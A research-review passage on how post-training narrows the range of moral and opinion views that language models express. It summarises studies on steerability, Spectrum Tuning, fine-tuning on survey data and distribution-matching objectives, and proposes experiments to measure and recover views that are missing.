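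Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, came closer to combining the two stages. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained further, after pretraining, on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They then used SFT to train copies of it on either general helpfulness data or coding data. A language model judged how well the answers to 30 English questions about the treatment of animals took animals' interests into account. The starting model scored 60 percent. The score fell to 36 percent after helpfulness training. After coding training it was 65 percent, which was not significantly different from the starting score.

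A view that earlier text had encouraged thus weakened without any training designed to oppose it, which is relevant to moral concerns that helpfulness data rarely mention. However, Seawell and colleagues varied only the post-training data, not the amount of compassion text, so the result doesn't show whether a view with a larger share of the earlier text would weaken less.

A crossed experiment would vary both the training text and the post-training. Researchers could train several small base models that differ only in the share of passages answering certain moral questions that express a minority view, say 0, 5, 20 and 50 percent. The total number of passages on each question would stay the same, and higher shares would come from new texts instead of repeated copies. Each base model would then go through every version of post-training. The table shows what the idealised theory predicts for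 two of the base models.

| Post-training on the question | Final share if the view has 5% of the text | Final share if the view has 20% of the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% |
| SFT with the view in 20% of examples | 20% | 20% |
| Preference tuning, raters evenly divided | 5% | 20% |
| Preference tuning, 60% of raters prefer the majority answer, β of 0.5 | 2.3% | 10% |

Comparing the two columns would show the effect of the corpus, and comparing rows would show the effect of post-training. Researchers could make both comparisons in odds, since the theory predicts that preference tuning divides a view's odds by the same factor (2.25 in the last row) whatever its share of the text. A larger factor for the rarer view would mean that skewed text makes a view more vulnerable to tuning. If the two base models still differed after identical SFT, the corpus would have an effect that SFT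 on the question doesn't erase.

The post-training data should cover some of the moral questions and leave out others, because *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* found such different results for covered and uncovered questions. The researchers would also need to measure default answers, steerability and recognition separately, and to collect written answers as well as multiple-choice ones. The base model trained without passages expressing the view would show what a model does when it could not have learned the view from direct statements.

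Training each base model from scratch would be the most expensive part. It would be cheaper to continue pretraining an existing base model on the chosen mix of passages, as Ramezani and Xu did with GPT-2 and survey answers. However, the existing model would already have learned opinions from its original corpus. Passages added at the end of pretraining may also affect its answers more than the same passages spread throughout.

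## Whether missing views can be recovered

Training new base models for a crossed experiment would be expensive. A cheaper approach is to take an existing model that doesn't express a particular view and measure how much added text it takes to get the model to express it. If a short prompt is enough, the model must already have learned the view, but if it takes a large amount of new text about the view, the model may never have learned it.

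### Recovery as a test

The more of a view the prompt or retraining data contains, the less its recovery shows that the model already knew it. Suppose a tuned model never condemns eating meat. If researchers ask it to answer as a Jain monk and it gives a detailed and accurate argument against eating meat, the argument must have come from its training. If the prompt includes five pages of Jain teaching, a model that knew nothing about Jainism could write a similar answer by paraphrasing them. Retraining a model to follow instructions adds nothing about Jainism, but retraining it on Jain sermons could teach it the view from scratch.

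Failure to recover a view is weaker evidence, since the tuned model may have lost an ability that its base model still has. Researchers also need to measure how quickly a model can learn a view that was absent from its training text. If a model can learn an invented moral code in 200 training updates, then restoring a missing view in 200 updates is no evidence that the model had already learned it.

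### Retraining models to recognise a view

Dierking and colleagues tested recovery on the twelve copies of Llama 3.1 that they had trained toward one side of a cultural disagreement. They gave each copy a description of one side, such as putting personal choice first, and two possible answers, then trained it to give the answer that matched the description. They covered both sides of every question but never told the model to adopt either one.

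| Measure | Original model | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answers on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Written default answers (4 = neutral, 7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Written answers when told to take a side (7 = that side) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The recovery took few updates and extended to questions about work and family, which the training did not cover and where steerability reached 94 and 93 percent. Ten of the twelve copies still chose the trained side in at least 92 percent of default answers, though one copy did so in only 35 percent. A model can therefore regain the ability to express a view on request while almost never expressing it by default.

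Some of these measurements are less reliable because, after recognition training, seven of the twelve copies put less than 20 percent of their probability on the answer letters. But steerability also averaged 95 percent in the five copies that kept at least half of their probability on those letters.

A more serious problem is that recognition training contains some of the missing view. Half of its target answers express the side that the earlier training had suppressed, and each of these is paired with a description of that side. The recognition and steering prompts are also worded similarly, as Dierking and colleagues caution, which adds to the problem.

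Their experiment with Pew questions gives another reason for caution, because the models ended up more steerable than they started. On political questions, steerability fell from 46 percent in the original model to 31 percent after one-sided training, then rose to 66 percent after recognition training. On religious questions that divide atheists and Protestants, it fell from 42 to 32 percent and then rose to 78 percent, though this test had only 50 questions. The original model may have lost some steerability in earlier post-training, but recognition training probably also taught the models which answers go with which group. Giving the original model the same recognition training would show how much of the gain is new learning.

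### Learning a perspective from examples

Another way to bring out a perspective is to put examples of it in the prompt. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In many of the tasks, the prompt lists one person's answers to several questions, and the model has to predict that person's next answer. The researchers compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B.

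They also developed a different post-training method, Spectrum Tuning, which trains a base model to predict each answer in such a list from the task description and the answers before it. Because the examples come from many people and processes with different answers, the model predicts best by spreading probability over the plausible answers and updating it as more examples appear.

The table shows how often one kind of model did worse or better than the base model. A lower loss means the model gave the real answer a higher probability. The Spectrum-tuned models were tested on sources that were not in their training data.

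| Model compared with the base model | Measure | Worse | No significant difference | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuned model | Accuracy, Spectrum Suite | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Ordinary tuned model | Loss, free-text tasks | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Ordinary tuned model | Accuracy, general ability tests | 2 | 13 | 8 |
| Spectrum-tuned model | Accuracy, multiple choice | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Spectrum-tuned model | Loss, multiple choice | 0 | 1 | 14 |
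| Spectrum-tuned model | Match to a known distribution | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Ordinary tuning helped more often than it hurt on tests with right answers. Its main harm was to the models' ability to adapt to a particular person or distribution.

Accuracy understates how much less probability the tuned model gives to uncommon answers. On individual answers to the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1 percent in the base model to 40.4 percent in the tuned one. But its loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of the person's real answer fell from 22 percent to 1.7 percent. The tuned model usually put nearly all its probability on one option and almost none on the others. With Spectrum Tuning, the typical probability was 26 percent.

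Spectrum Tuning normally starts from a base model, so it avoids the damage instead of repairing it. In a separate test, the researchers applied it to tuned models. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target distributions (the square of the distance used earlier) fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as when training started from base models and slightly better than the 0.083 of base models without Spectrum Tuning. The ability to match a distribution was therefore almost fully recoverable. Recovery was less complete for learning from examples, where the loss stayed 5 to 8 percent higher than when training started from base models.

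This training did add new content, since its 38,800 sequences included many people's opinions. The choice of data also mattered. When the researchers trained base models on 3,900 sequences of tasks with right answers, the divergence rose to 0.111, compared with 0.086 for the same number of Spectrum Suite sequences.

A model's ability to adapt to examples doesn't prove that it learned the perspective in training. Some Spectrum Suite tasks use random number distributions that a model can learn only from the prompt. Similarly, a model that predicts a vegetarian's next answer from ten earlier ones could be relying on those ten answers and on general patterns in which opinions go together.

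### Training on survey answers

When a prompt gives only the name of a group, the model has to supply the group's opinions itself. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) found that the base model Llama 2 7B did this poorly. When they named different education levels, its predictions did not reproduce the pattern of differences between the real groups.

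They then trained models on 3,229 Pew questions. Each prompt named one of 22 groups of Americans, and the models were trained to predict the share of that group choosing each answer. They tested the models on 500 contentious questions from other Pew polls and 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from people's answers, where 0 is a perfect match.

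| Model | Pew, before | Pew, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 0.308 | 0.109 | 0.383 | 0.148 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Uniform guessing gives 0.178 on the Pew questions and 0.208 on the General Social Survey. Resampling the real respondents gives about 0.03 on both, which is the best a model could realistically do.

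The chat model started out much worse than uniform guessing but nearly caught up with the base model on the Pew questions. It remained further behind on the General Social Survey. Post-training may therefore have left a lasting disadvantage on less familiar questions, though this comparison covers only one pair of models.

To compare groups, Suh and colleagues calculated how much training closed the gap between a model's original distance and the best realistic distance. For Llama 2 7B, training closed an average of 47 percent of the gap for the 22 groups in the training data. Muslims and Hindus gained least among these groups, at about 38 and 39 percent. The average for groups left out of the training data was 43 percent, but it was only 30 percent for Orthodox Christians and 28 percent for people whose race was recorded as "other". The researchers suspect that the "other" category mixes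 too many backgrounds to predict from the groups used in training.

Training on just each group's most popular answer reduced the Pew distance only slightly, from 0.173 to 0.163. Training on the full shares of answers reduced it to 0.106. A developer who represents each group by its typical opinion would therefore do little to recover the views of people who disagree with their own group.

The first quarter of the training data produced 72 to 78 percent of the total improvement, as one would expect if training mostly taught the models to use what they already knew. Further gains came slowly, and Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to reduce its distance from 0.096 to 0.07. These later gains look more like learning new facts about opinion, but the study can't separate the two processes.

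Survey training doesn't always generalise so well. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared an earlier survey-training method with their own method, which uses only prompts. Their method divides a country's population into demographic groups, has a model write several perspectives for each group, predicts answers from each perspective and averages the results. It uses public population statistics but no survey answers. The table gives Jensen-Shannon distances on international survey questions that the survey training did not cover.

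| Tuned model | Asked directly | After survey training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.327 | 0.217 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.417 | 0.362 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.394 | 0.539 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.406 | 0.314 |

The prompt-only method scored between 0.270 and 0.292 on all four models. It beat survey training on every model except Mistral, and Qwen2.5 did worse after survey training than when asked directly.

Prompts alone therefore appeared to recover a good deal of opinion from tuned models, but averaging many overconfident predictions also produces a more even distribution, which can reduce the distance without any real knowledge of the groups. Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their estimated size. Wu and colleagues link this to larger errors for the larger groups, but one would also expect it if much of the benefit came from evening out the answers.

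### The distribution each repair aims for

Developers could also change the training objective so that it doesn't narrow a model's answers, but they would then have to decide what distribution of views the model should have. If they preserve the base model's distribution, a view that makes up 5 percent of the training text will make up 5 percent of the answers, even if 20 percent of people hold it.

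Soft Preference Learning, by Slocum and colleagues, aims for the shares among raters. It replaces the single β of ordinary preference tuning with two settings. A higher α makes answers more varied, and a higher β keeps them closer to those the starting model finds probable. The optimal probability of an answer y is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p(y)^(1/α)

where p(y) is the share of raters who prefer it. When α equals β, this is the same as ordinary tuning. When α is 1, the raters' shares enter the formula unchanged, but the starting model's probabilities still weight the result. The table applies the formula to a view that has 5 percent of the text.

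| Settings | Raters evenly divided | 40% of raters prefer the view | 20% of raters prefer the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, β = 0.1 (ordinary) | 5% | 0.09% | 0.000005% |
| α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 19% | 2.9% | 0.02% |
| α = 1, β = 0.1 | 43% | 33% | 16% |
| α = 1, β = 1 (ordinary) | 5% | 3.4% | 1.3% |

With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the results are close to the raters' own shares, which would correct most of the corpus skew if the raters were representative of the public. With both at 1, all of the skew remains. The column for evenly divided raters shows that the method can raise a view's share just by evening out the starting model's probabilities. A position that nobody holds would rise just as much if it had the same share of the text and raters found it equally acceptable.

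In longer answers, evening out probabilities also makes clumsy or irrelevant text more likely. Slocum and colleagues found that quality eventually fell as α rose, and the best results came from values between ordinary tuning and α = 1. Their main experiments measured the variety and quality of answers, but not how well they matched public opinion.

Stance-distribution matching, which Dierking and colleagues propose, uses a target that the developer chooses. The developer specifies how often each position should appear, and training penalises the model for departing from those shares. If λ is the strength of this penalty, the optimal odds between two positions are

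(odds after ordinary tuning)^(β/(β+λ)) × (target odds)^(λ/(β+λ))

In the earlier worked example, 20 percent of people hold a view, 5 percent of the text expresses it, and ordinary tuning with β at 0.1 left it in 0.09 percent of answers. With λ at 1, a 5 percent target copied from the base model raises that share to 3.5 percent, and a 20 percent target taken from a survey raises it to 13 percent. Both targets reverse most of the narrowing from tuning, but only the survey target corrects any of the skew in the text.

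Dierking and colleagues tested the method in two preliminary runs. In the first, they rewarded competitive answers and set a target for attitudes to authority. The probability of competitive answers rose from 43 to 97 percent, and the KL divergence from the authority target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the divergence fell only from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because the reward conflicted with the target. The researchers chose symmetrical targets instead of taking them from surveys, and they did not test whether the method preserves steerability.

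Rare views would be harder to control this way. The method pools answers across questions, so a model could meet a 5 percent target by always condemning one practice and never condemning any other. Setting a target for each question would avoid this but require more samples. The experiments drew eight answers per question, and a view with a 5 percent share would appear in only about a third of those sets of eight.

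### Whether a recovered view is authentic

A model that argues for a view on request may still give an outsider's caricature of it. Suh and colleagues cite several studies in which models gave stereotyped or biased predictions for under-represented groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that tuned models exaggerate differences between groups, which also suggests caricature.

Tests of steerability can miss this problem. Dierking and colleagues used a model to rate written answers and told it to judge only the position taken, not how well the answer was written. A crude caricature of group loyalty could therefore score 7, while a thoughtful defence that conceded something to individual freedom might score 5. The rise from 6.28 to 6.63 after recognition training means the answers took the requested side more strongly, but they may not represent it any better.

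The multiple-choice questions are similarly limited. GPT-4 wrote them, and research students checked and revised them, so a model can succeed by matching a description to GPT-4's version of each side. The disagreements are also familiar, such as whether to defer to a team leader, and the training text probably contains many arguments for both sides. Recovering these positions is little evidence that a model could recover a moral tradition with few written sources.

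For such a tradition, outsiders may have written much of the available text. A model could learn from encyclopedias that many Jains avoid root vegetables, but not how Jains reason about difficult cases. Training on surveys wouldn't fill this gap, because it teaches how many people choose each answer but not why. Surveys also reach few members of small groups. In one of the Pew polls that Suh and colleagues used, Hindus made up 0.9 percent of the sample and Muslims 0.7 percent. SimBench found that, even for well-documented religions, tuned models predicted answers less accurately when the prompt described how actively people practised their faith.

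A better test could involve members of a tradition. Some members, a base model and its tuned version would all answer the same new moral cases, and other members would judge the answers without knowing their source. If the judges accepted the base model's answers but not the tuned model's, post-training would be the likely cause of the loss. If they rejected both, researchers could add writings from the tradition to the prompt and repeat the test. If the answers improved only then, that would suggest the models had lacked the text.
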